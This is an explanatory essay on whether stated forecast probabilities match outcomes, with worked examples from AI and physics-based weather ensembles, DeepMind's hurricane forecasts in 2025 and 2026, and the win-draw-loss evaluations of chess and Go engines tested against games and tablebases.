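A fairer test fixes the threshold in advance and counts every day, including those when the model predicted an extreme that never came. Wessel and colleagues did this for heat over land in 2022, using the operational GenCast, WeatherNext 2 and ENS. They added up each model's stated chances of passing each threshold and compared the total with the number of times it was passed. Three days ahead, about 97 heat records occurred for every 100 implied by WeatherNext 2's forecasts, and about 95 for every 100 implied by GenCast's. Only ENS, the physics-based ensemble, seriously underestimated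 record heat, with 148 records for every 100 its forecasts implied.

The researchers also checked how far temperatures rose above each threshold. They compared these temperatures only with the part of the forecast above the same threshold, so the selection applied equally to both. Both AI ensembles passed this test too.

ENS missed between 39% and 45% of the records, meaning that they were hotter than every ensemble member. GenCast missed 11% to 21%, and WeatherNext 2 missed 9% to 17%. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was above all 50 ENS members even in the forecast made 12 hours ahead. But counting only missed records favors systems that exaggerate the chance of a record, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. A statistically adjusted version of ENS missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, partly because it overstated their likelihood. Only 72 records occurred for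 every 100 that its probabilities implied.

Wessel and colleagues measured this calibration against ECMWF's analysis, which the AI models had trained on. When they used weather station measurements instead, both AI models still gave better probabilities of record heat than ENS, but about half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles. They studied only heat, in a single year and up to five days ahead, so their results don't show whether AI ensembles give ranges that are too narrow for extreme rain.

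### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, on weather that broke local records. All of these models give a single forecast rather than an ensemble. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. HRES did better on heat, cold and wind.

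The comparison used the same events for every model, but including only events that broke a record favors HRES. HRES forecasts a single possible outcome, so it predicts extremes more often than the AI models, whose forecasts stay close to the average of the possible outcomes. The comparison counts the extremes HRES predicted correctly but leaves out its false alarms.

Zhang later worked with Biegert and other colleagues to count the false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) compared HRES with three AI models over land in 2022, at lead times from one to ten days. HRES again had the smallest errors on record-breaking days. The table compares HRES with Aurora, the AI model with the fewest false alarms.

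| Type of record | Model | Real records it missed | Predicted records that did not happen | Records predicted per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 152 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 95 |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 99 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 15 |

When Biegert and colleagues used a score that also counts false alarms, the AI models beat HRES at longer lead times. That score may favour them too much, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. An emergency planner who would rather prepare unnecessarily than be caught unprepared could reasonably prefer HRES.

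The models differed mainly in calibration and were about equally informative about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated each model's forecasts before comparing them and found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings.

The choice of reference data can also reverse the ranking. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, examined two-day forecasts of heat records in 2020. Against ERA5, the typical error was 2.3 °C for HRES and 1.4 °C for GraphCast. When they measured the same events against ECMWF's analysis, HRES's error fell to 0.9 °C and GraphCast's stayed at 1.4 °C. For record winds, however, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The finding that AI models underestimate record winds when they occur is therefore more robust than the finding about heat,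 though it still relies on selecting days by their outcomes.

### Wrong forecasts and wrong probabilities

Zhang and colleagues found errors in the forecasts, not in stated uncertainty. HRES and the AI models they tested each give one value with no range or probability, so their calibration cannot be checked as an ensemble's can.

An ensemble's average forecast can be wrong on record days even when its probabilities are right. Suppose it gives a 5% chance of record heat on each of 1,000 days, and 50 of them set records. The 5% matches how often records occurred, but the average forecast may have been too cool on all 50 record days. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that selecting only extreme days is enough to make even the best possible average forecast fall short on them. Raising the threshold for what counts as extreme can increase the shortfall, so larger errors on more extreme records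 don't by themselves show that a model is unable to predict them.

The same researchers tested stated probabilities by comparing four AI ensembles with ENS over land in 2022. They used a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record but includes every day. Scored against ERA5, all four AI ensembles beat ENS on heat, by 18% to 34% two days ahead and by 2% to 10% ten days ahead. All four also beat ENS on cold, and three beat it on wind.

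A better score did not always mean better forecasts of the records that were set. About 99% of the improvement in WeatherNext 2's score for two-day heat forecasts came from days without a record, when it gave record heat a lower probability than ENS did. On days when records were set, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than ENS's.

The probabilities were also less accurate for temperatures far above the old records. The researchers raised the heat threshold to two standard deviations above each record, using the standard deviation of that month's highest temperatures over past years. For forecasts made two days ahead, the table compares the number of such events expected from each ensemble's probabilities with the number in ERA5.

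| Ensemble | Implied events for each real one |
|---|---|
| ENS | 8.3 |
| GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast | 2.5 |
| U-Cast | 2.2 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.68 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | 0.64 |

Only 28 real cases passed this threshold, and some probably belonged to the same heatwaves, so the exact figures mean little. But the AI ensembles clearly do not all err in the same direction. For similarly extreme winds ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied more than five times as many events as occurred. ENS's large excess of heat events contrasts with the shortfall found by Wessel and colleagues, who used a different reference and looked at records broken by any margin.

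### Storms missing from the training data

A new local record may still resemble weather from elsewhere in the world in a model's training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* discusses a harder case, the "gray swan", an extreme event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained two versions of FourCastNet, an NVIDIA weather model, for their 2025 paper *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained the first on all the available data from 1979 to 2015. For the second, they removed every tropical cyclone in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest of the five categories, to create artificial gray swans, storms stronger than any in the training data. They then tested both versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

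The model trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate on global weather as the one trained with them, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. When the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model still had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in other basins.

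This experiment is the clearest evidence here that AI forecasts can fail beyond their training data, because the researchers changed the training data themselves. Overall scores can hide this kind of failure, since they barely changed when the storms were left out. But FourCastNet gave single forecasts, so we can't tell whether an ensemble trained this way would have given wider ranges or been confidently wrong.

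Operational models have trained on strong cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational ones, GenCast and FGN, beat ENS on CRPS by a larger margin near cyclones than globally. Wessel and colleagues also found no sign that limits on extrapolation currently make AI ensembles worse than ENS at forecasting record heat, though they don't rule out such limits.

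### Correcting the ranges as outcomes arrive

The method that Asch and colleagues used to widen ranges after misses and narrow them after successes is called online conformal prediction. It adds the same amount of padding to both ends of a range and updates that padding whenever an outcome arrives. For a 90% range, the rule is

new padding = old padding + *η* × (*miss* − 0.1)

where *miss* is 1 if the truth fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The step size *η* sets how quickly the padding changes.

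Suppose *η* is 0.5 °C and the padding is 1 °C. The ensemble forecasts a temperature of 18 to 26 °C five days ahead, which the method widens to 17 to 27 °C. The actual temperature is 28 °C, a miss, so the padding grows by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 °C, to 1.45 °C. Each of the next nine outcomes falls inside its range and reduces the padding by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 °C, so after the ninth the padding is back to 1 °C.

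If two in ten miss, the padding grows by 0.5 °C over those ten forecasts and keeps growing until misses become rarer. If misses are too rare, the padding shrinks and can become negative, which makes the range narrower than the ensemble's.

Adding up the updates shows that, after *T* outcomes, the share of misses equals 10% plus the total change in padding divided by *η* × *T*. If the padding has grown by 2 °C after 1,000 outcomes, the share of misses is 10% + 2/(0.5 × 1,000) = 10.4%. The padding can't grow forever, because a wide enough range would contain every possible temperature and the misses would stop. The share of misses therefore approaches 10% as outcomes accumulate.

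This guarantee requires no assumptions about the model's quality or the pattern of its errors. It holds even if the climate changes, as long as the temperature stays within fixed limits. Asch and colleagues proved that it also holds despite the delay between a forecast and its outcome.

The tests used a closely related version of the method that adjusts percentiles instead of degrees, so the same step size suits every climate. Average coverage came within one percentage point of the target in days and within a tenth of a point after about a month. The CRPS barely changed, so the method did not achieve this coverage by making the ranges needlessly wide.

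The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a method could satisfy it with ranges that are too wide all summer and too narrow all winter. The guarantee also doesn't apply to extreme days on their own. The correction improved average coverage on those days but left it short of the target, and it helped very little for extreme rain. Even a perfect forecaster would fall somewhat short on extreme days. To contain 90% of the hottest days, the one in the earlier example would have to give ranges that were too wide over all days.

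The method also needs a separate correction for every place, lead time, variable and confidence level. This loses the correlation between forecasts for neighbouring places, so the corrected ranges can't directly show how uncertain a region's total rainfall is. Because the method pads both ends of the range equally, it doesn't correct a forecast that is consistently too warm or too cold, and can only widen the range until the truth falls inside often enough.

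If the observations stop, the padding stays at its last value and becomes an ordinary recalibration. Even when observations continue, few of them are of extreme weather. Asch and colleagues had two AIFS ENS forecasts a week, or about 310 over three years. If 5% of days were extreme, each place would have only about 16 extreme outcomes from which to learn a separate correction.

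## Hurricane forecasts against human forecasters in 2025 and 2026

When a tropical cyclone is active in the Atlantic or eastern Pacific, specialists at the US National Hurricane Center forecast its position and maximum wind up to five days ahead and update the forecast every six hours. Since June 2025, Google DeepMind has published live forecasts of the same storms from an AI ensemble.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, WeatherNext Cyclones. Most AI weather models are trained on maps with grid squares about 28 km wide, which are too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds. WeatherNext Cyclones was also trained on records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The developers converted each record into extra map layers that mark the storm's centre with a blurred spot and give its wind speed and size. The model predicts these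 layers along with the rest of the weather, and a tracking program follows the spots from one six-hour step to the next.

### Errors in 2025

Cangialosi and colleagues compared the official forecasts with the average of DeepMind's ensemble, only for times when both were available. That excluded the first two Atlantic storms of the season and the first five in the eastern Pacific. This table gives the average position error in nautical miles.

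| Time ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

The next table gives the average error in maximum wind speed, in knots (1 knot is 1.15 mph).

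| Time ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 2 days | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 4 days | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

DeepMind predicted where storms would go better than the human forecasters did, with errors 18% smaller three days ahead in the Atlantic and 27% smaller four days ahead in the eastern Pacific. The human forecasters predicted wind speed about as well as DeepMind in the Atlantic and better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

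The human forecasters could see the DeepMind model's output while preparing their forecasts. Each run arrives too late for the official forecast issued for the same hour, so the forecasters had the previous run. The comparison also uses an earlier run, shifted to match the storm's latest position. If the forecasters had copied this shifted run, their track errors would have been smaller at most lead times.

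Evacuations are costly, and a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to act on. The Hurricane Center therefore knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, as Lowry (2026) explains in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. The official forecast did not surpass every individual model on storm tracks in 2025, although Hogsett says in *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, published by the National Weather Service, that it surpasses any individual model in general.

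### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa was the most destructive Atlantic hurricane of 2025. A week before landfall, forecast models disagreed about its path, and DeepMind's was one that correctly predicted both the path and the storm's Category 5 strength (Michigan Public, 2025). Melissa's winds then doubled from 70 to 140 mph in 24 hours (Down To Earth, *Hurricane Melissa turned sharply to devastate Jamaica*). On 28 October it struck western Jamaica with winds of up to 185 mph.

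Endigest, a site that publishes AI-written summaries, gives two of the ensemble's probabilities from a DeepMind post. The ensemble put the chance that Melissa would come ashore as a Category 5 hurricane at 80% five days before landfall, around 23 October, and at close to 100% two days later. It is unclear whether these percentages cover the place of landfall as well as the storm's strength. There don't appear to be any published probabilities for Melissa's track alone.

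Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) credits the forecast with helping the Hurricane Center to warn Jamaica early. But the forecast's success is weak evidence that 80% was the right probability. A badly overconfident model whose 80% forecasts came true only half the time would still have had a 50% chance of a success like this one, so the outcome favours a calibrated model over that one by only 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1. The later forecast of nearly 100% adds little evidence because it concerned the same storm.

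Melissa also became the standard example because the forecast succeeded, which is another instance of the forecaster's dilemma. A fair test would cover every storm to which the ensemble gave a high chance of Category 5 winds, including any that stayed weak. Hogsett praises the AI models' early forecasts of Melissa but notes that traditional models did better on some other storms.

### The 2026 season and Hurricane Isaias

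DeepMind kept its lead in forecasting storm tracks in 2026, according to preliminary figures through 6 September that Lowry reports from James Franklin, a former Hurricane Center branch chief. In these figures, DeepMind's wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and both were less accurate than those from HCCA, a program that combines several models and corrects their usual biases.

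Those figures include no Atlantic hurricanes because the season's first, Isaias, formed in October. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models initially predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. On 7 October the Hurricane Center moved its forecast track east, but EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) notes that the new track was still west of DeepMind's. Two days later, Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 hurricane.

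Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind's forecasts three days ahead predicted the landfall time to within a few hours. The main European and American physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late.

DeepMind has also enlarged its ensemble, from 50 members in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026, and is running an experimental 64-member version based on WeatherNext 3. More members make rare outcomes easier to see, but they can't correct a model whose forecasts are too similar to each other. If an outcome has a 1% chance, an ensemble of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time even if the model is perfectly calibrated, while an ensemble of 1,000 will almost never miss it.

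### The best track and the right probabilities

The Hurricane Center's error tables measure only the accuracy of DeepMind's central forecast. News reports tend to treat that accuracy as proof that the forecast's confidence is also reliable, which is a separate claim.

Suppose two ensembles of 50 both have an average track that ends at Destin. In one, 45 members come ashore within 50 miles of the town. In the other, 15 do, and the rest are scattered along the coast on both sides. Their average tracks have the same error, but the ensembles give very different probabilities of a hit on a city 100 miles away that is deciding whether to evacuate. An average can also hide a split forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* shows that some forecasts of Typhoon Bualoi in 2025 from ENS, the European physics-based ensemble, fell into several clusters of possible positions.

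The "cone" on hurricane maps shows the uncertainty in the official track forecast. The Hurricane Center sets its width so that two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the past five years would fall inside. For Atlantic forecasts in 2026, the circles that form the cone have a radius of 95 nautical miles at three days and 200 at five days. On average, the cone should therefore contain the storm's center about two-thirds of the time, but it is equally wide for storms that are easy or hard to predict. An ensemble can narrow its range when a storm is predictable, which is more useful if the narrowing is justified.

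One published score for Isaias does use the whole ensemble. The weather company HurriLab calculated the fair energy score, which extends the fair CRPS to positions on a map. DeepMind's ensembles scored best, followed by the European and American AI ensembles, with the physics-based ones well behind. Hogsett, who founded HurriLab after leaving the Hurricane Center, co-wrote the paper on DeepMind's model.

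An ensemble can get a good energy score, like a good CRPS, even if its spread is wrong. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve. If an ensemble's average position has a typical error of 100 km in each direction (north–south and east–west) and its spread matches, its expected score is 89 km. An ensemble with a typical error of 60 km but only half the spread it needs is overconfident, yet its expected score is 57 km, which is much better. A single storm also isn't enough to tell which case applies.

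### Published checks of the probabilities

In the most direct check, the model's developers, Alet and colleagues, tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024, after retraining it for each year on data from earlier years only. For storm positions, the spread-skill ratio was close to 1 at most lead times, about as good as that of ENS. DeepMind's ensemble was also more accurate, with an average error of 230 km five days ahead, compared with 370 km for ENS. Its spread was therefore narrower than that of ENS, in line with its smaller errors.

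The system's wind-speed forecasts were slightly overconfident, though much better calibrated than those of ENS or GenCast. Its stated chances of rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours, generally matched how often it happened. Its probabilities of damaging winds at particular places were also well calibrated, apart from slight overconfidence about the strongest winds.

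This is good evidence for the track probabilities, with some limits. DeepMind staff and several Hurricane Center forecasters, including Cangialosi, co-wrote the paper. The track and wind-speed tests included only storms that every compared model had predicted. In the paper's *Peer Review File*, a referee warned that this favours cautious systems that miss many storms but forecast the remaining few well.

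The researchers tested the 2025 season separately, but they evaluated the central forecasts and not the probabilities. The same referee had independently tested DeepMind's live forecasts and found that they gave better probabilities for wind speed and rapid intensification than existing models did, but the review includes no figures. No one appears to have published a calibration check of the live ensemble for 2025 or 2026.

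*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* comes closest, with a retrospective test on 2025 storms from around the world. For each storm, the researchers turned the ensemble's predicted positions into a smooth probability map and looked up the probability at the storm's actual position. FGN, the method behind DeepMind's model, gave that position a higher probability than ENS did for about 90% of 41 storms. On average, FGN's probability was about 2.5 times as high as ENS's.

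FGN's wind forecasts in that study had too little spread and were often too weak. But the researchers took those winds from WeatherNext 2's ordinary weather maps. WeatherNext Cyclones gets its wind speeds from the layers trained on storm records, so it may not have the same fault. The position test left out ensemble members in which the storm never formed and covered only storms that became hurricanes, so it can't show whether the ensemble predicts too many storms or too few.

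### What 13 storms can show

Even a full calibration check of the 2025 Atlantic season would have settled little. Suppose that for each of the season's 13 storms, an ensemble had drawn a region with a 90% chance of containing the storm's position three days later. If the 90% is correct and the storms are independent, the chance of exactly *k* misses is

C(13, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹³⁻ᵏ

where C(13, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* storms from 13. This gives a 25% chance of no misses, 37% of one and 24% of two. The remaining 13% is the chance of three or more. A perfectly calibrated ensemble would therefore miss at least three storms in about one season out of eight.

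The same calculation shows how easily an overconfident ensemble could pass.

| True coverage of the "90%" regions | Chance of 0 to 2 misses | Chance of 3 or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 13% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 20% | 80% |

An ensemble whose regions miss twice as often as they should would still have two misses or fewer in half of all seasons.

Cangialosi and colleagues had 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic comparison, but these came from at most 11 storms. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share the same errors, so the 59 forecasts provide far less evidence than forecasts of 59 separate storms would. The comparison of average track errors has the same weakness, although DeepMind's lead is more convincing now that it has appeared in two seasons and more than one ocean.

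With 100 independent storms, a tester could reject the 90% claim after 16 or more misses. This rule would wrongly reject a calibrated ensemble 4% of the time and wrongly accept one with 80% coverage 13% of the time. The Atlantic, at 13 storms a year, would take almost eight seasons to produce 100. Counting all oceans would cut that to about two years, since 53 cyclones reached hurricane strength worldwide in the 2025 sample that *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* used. But the same model would have to forecast all of those storms, and DeepMind is already testing a replacement.

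## Chess evaluations against game results and proven outcomes

An Atlantic hurricane season yields about 13 independent tests of a forecast, while the chess engine Stockfish played more than two million test games against near-copies of itself in under two weeks of August 2026. For some chess positions, a computer can also prove the right answer, which is not possible in weather forecasting.

Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are two of the strongest chess engines, and both are open source.

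### What +1.00 claims

Engines traditionally measured an advantage in pawns, so +1.00 meant White was ahead by the equivalent of one pawn. According to Stockfish's documentation, this stopped making sense once a neural network judged the positions and material counted for less. In November 2022, the developers rescaled the number so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*, 2022). An evaluation of 0.00 means equal chances of winning and losing, with a draw almost certain.

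The chance of winning comes from a logistic curve, which appears in a copy of the source code on Hugging Face:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^((*a* − *x*)/*b*))

Here *x* is the engine's internal score, *a* is the score at which the chance of winning reaches 50%, and *b* sets how gradually that chance rises. Replacing *x* with −*x* gives the chance of losing, and the remaining probability is the chance of a draw. The number on the screen is *x* divided by *a*.

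Both *a* and *b* depend on how much material is left, where a pawn counts as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A full board has 78 points. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) gives the latest fit, from 1 September 2026. With 58 points on the board, *a* is about 304 and *b* about 61. If the internal score is 213, the screen shows 213/304 = +0.70. The exponent is (304 − 213)/61 = 1.5, so the chance of winning is 1/(1 + 4.5), or 18%. The chance of losing is about 0.02%, which leaves 82% for a draw.

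| Evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | under 0.1% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | under 0.1% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |

These percentages should be well calibrated for Stockfish's games against itself, because the developers fitted the curve to those games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) reports that the first version, introduced that year, matched the data closely, especially for chances between 5% and 95%. The latest fit used 109 million positions from 2,046,412 games. Positions from the same game share one result, so the evidence is closer to two million cases than to 109 million, which is still plenty for a curve with eight coefficients.

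The match between evaluations and results holds for particular conditions. According to Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, the developers restrict the data to games between versions of nearly equal strength, each running on a single processor thread with one minute for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move. The games start from openings that favour one side, because engines this strong draw almost every game from a balanced start.

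The calibration also becomes inaccurate when the engine changes. The September refit lowered *a* from 385 to 304, so a position that had shown +0.78 now shows about +1.00. If *b* was also 61 under the old curve, that curve had implied a 21% chance of winning in positions that Stockfish won half the time. The refit changed the numbers but not their order, and Stockfish plays exactly as before.

Leela needs no such conversion. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* explains that Leela's networks have predicted the chances of a win, draw and loss separately since July 2019. Before that, they predicted only the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. In a sample output, Leela gives a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss, for an expected score of 55.7%. A position with an 11.4% chance of a win, an 88.6% chance of a draw and no risk of losing has the same expected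 score, but a player who must avoid losing would much prefer it.

Stockfish and Leela can disagree sharply about how settled a game is. In one championship game, Stockfish showed 0.00 from move 22 on, while Leela put the chance of a draw below 50% until move 50. The game ended in a draw, but one result isn't enough to establish which engine was better calibrated.

### Engines, grandmasters and amateurs

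Millions of people see these evaluations beside games between humans, who don't play like Stockfish. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* examines how well strong players score from positions with a given Stockfish evaluation. Its author analysed about 4,500 recent games and kept those in which one player was rated over 2500 and the opponent's rating was within 50 points.

The chess site Lichess already had a curve of this kind, based on online players rated 2300. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to

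expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*kc*))

where *c* is the evaluation in hundredths of a pawn and *k* sets the steepness. Lichess uses a *k* of 0.00368. The best fit for the grandmasters was 0.00755, about twice as steep. The table shows what each curve implies, with a draw counting as half a point.

| Evaluation | Stockfish against itself | Grandmasters | Online players rated 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
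| +0.50 | 54% | 59% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 75% | 68% | 59% |
| +2.00 | over 99% | 82% | 68% |

The curves are based on different versions of Stockfish, so small gaps between them mean little, but the gaps at +2.00 are large. When Stockfish plays itself, the side with that advantage almost always wins, while the online players score only about two-thirds of the available points from there. An evaluation can therefore be calibrated for engine games but badly overconfident for human ones.

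The grandmasters score better than Stockfish does at +0.50. A small advantage is rarely enough to beat a near-perfect defender, but human defenders make mistakes.

Human players sometimes fail to win even with a huge advantage. The logistic curve for grandmasters overestimates their scores at evaluations of about +3 and above, so the author preferred a curve that rises more slowly. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025) plots more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated around 2000. The expected score of the player who is ahead levels off at about 97.5%, so opponents who were hopelessly behind still scored about 2.5%, the equivalent of winning one game in 40 or drawing one in 20. The slope of the curve also depends on the players' rating, which raises the question in the notes of whose win expectation an analyst should use.

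Fitting a separate curve for each rating would correct the averages, but it would ignore the difficulty of the position, so an easy +1.00 and a difficult one would still get the same chance of winning. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied millions of human decisions in endgames and found that difficulty predicted mistakes better than either the player's skill or the time available.

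### Calibration when the answer is fixed

Under perfect play, the rules of chess fix the result of every position, so White's true chance of winning is either 0% or 100%. In this sense, a claim that White has a 50% chance can't be exactly right about any single position.

An engine's estimates can still be calibrated over many positions. If it gives each of 1,000 positions a 70% chance of being won, about 700 of them should be wins under perfect play. The 70% describes the engine's uncertainty about a result that is already settled, like a doctor's estimate that there is a 70% chance a bone is broken.

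The share of positions that are won under perfect play needn't equal the share that the engine wins. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 positions rated +1.00 are truly won and the other 400 are drawn. When the engine plays itself from these positions, it draws 120 of the won ones and wins 20 of the drawn ones after mistakes by the other side. It therefore wins 500 games, so reading +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning is perfectly calibrated for self-play but 10 percentage points too low for perfect play.

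The answer also depends on which positions people test. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which the player to move can force checkmate. After examining 60 million positions, Leela had not found the checkmate and gave its top move a 5.9% chance of winning. The estimate was very wrong about this position, but a calibrated engine should make such errors, because about 6% of the positions it rates at 6% should be wins. The puzzle shows that the error can happen but not how often, because composers look for positions that defeat the solver.

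Anderson and colleagues point out that two moves can both lead to a draw with perfect play, even though one makes the opponent much more likely to make a mistake. An engine that rated both at exactly 0.00 would be right about perfect play but wouldn't help a player choose between them.

### Leela against tablebases

Tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used them in *On the Road to Perfection?* to test Leela on every three- and four-piece position, across nine types of endgame, in which the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only made a win slower.

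Haque (2021), in a thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, added a sample of 830,716 positions with a queen and rook against a queen. The table gives the share of mistakes by the stronger of two networks. Leela plays its network's top-ranked move when search is off, and explores possible continuations for a set number of steps when search is on.

| Pieces | No search | 400 steps | 1,600 steps |
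|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.009% | 0 | 0 |
| Four | 0.23% | 0.003% | 0.0004% |
| Five | 1.86% | 0.09% | 0.03% |

With 400 steps, Leela made 714 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions, or about one in 29,000. The rate was about 25 times as high with five pieces, although that sample came from a single, difficult type of endgame. Nobody can count the mistakes at the start of a game, when there are 32 pieces on the board.

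On its own, the network made mistakes most often in positions whose distance from checkmate was rare. This may be because it had seen few similar positions in training, but Haque did not measure how often they occurred there.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) ran a similar test on both engines. Without search, each chose the wrong move in between 1% and 2% of positions. Stockfish's error rate was only 0.26% in endgames with a queen and rook against a lone pawn. That overall rate doesn't show that 87% of the mistakes came when the pawn was under attack, where a human player would usually capture it.

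All these tests grade moves, and an engine can choose a good move as long as it ranks the moves correctly. If it gives a winning move an expected score of 60% and a drawing move 55%, it will play the winning move, even though the true figures are 100% and 50%. Near-perfect play is therefore evidence of good discrimination, but not of calibration. Haque and colleagues left the accuracy of Leela's evaluations for future work.

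Their individual examples do include some evaluations. In one position, White has a pawn about to become a queen, Black has a rook, and White can choose among three king moves. Before any search, Leela's network rated these moves as follows, with its scale from −1 to 1 converted to expected scores.

| King moves to | Leela's expected score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| c3 | 96% | 50% (draw) |
| d3 | 93% | 100% (win) |
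| d5 | 69% | 100% (win) |

Of the three moves, Leela assigned the highest confidence to the only one that gave up the win. It took about 12,000 search steps to switch to a different move.

More search usually helps, but not always. In one five-piece position, Leela's first choice was a winning move. After 36 search steps it switched to a move that only draws, and it didn't settle on a winning move again until after more than 80,000 steps. The search averages the network's evaluations of later positions, so when many of those are wrong in the same direction, searching further adds more wrong evaluations to the average.

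An engine can also avoid the problem by consulting a tablebase during its search. Since version 16, Stockfish has shown a score close to 200.00 when it finds a forced route to a tablebase win. This score indicates a proven win rather than an estimated probability, and its last digits show how many moves away the tablebase position is.

Go has no tablebases, because the board fills up during play instead of emptying. But some Go endgames split into separate regions that mathematicians can solve exactly. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on 120 of these positions, in which White can win by half a point. Playing White with a small search against an exact solver, KataGo won 109 and lost 11. A forecast of 91% would have been calibrated for KataGo's own results, even though White wins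 all 120 positions with perfect play. In one of the paper's examples, KataGo estimated the chance of winning at 30% to 34% in a won position, and a search of 200,000 steps did not find the winning move.

### Connect Four, Chomp and Othello

Smaller games allow the same comparison from the first move to the last. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), Kong, Ram and Yu define superhuman play as performing above human level or better than strong practical opponents, and perfect play as making an optimal move in every legal position. They trained programs using the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that Leela imitates, and compared the programs' moves with those of exact solvers.

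In 60 games of Connect Four against themselves, the programs chose a move that the solver rated best 78.5% of the time. Every game contained at least one mistake, and the first usually came within the opening few moves. In positions reached by random moves, the programs matched the solver in only 33 of 56 cases. The solver's scores favour quick wins and slow losses, so some mismatches may have been slower wins. Other mismatches did change the result. In the sample game that the researchers plot, the true value switches repeatedly between win, draw and loss.

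Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns picking a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. On the square 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the program found a winning move every time one existed in the games examined. On the 9×10 and 10×11 boards, it matched the solver only 61% and 47% of the time, respectively, and its first move was always wrong.

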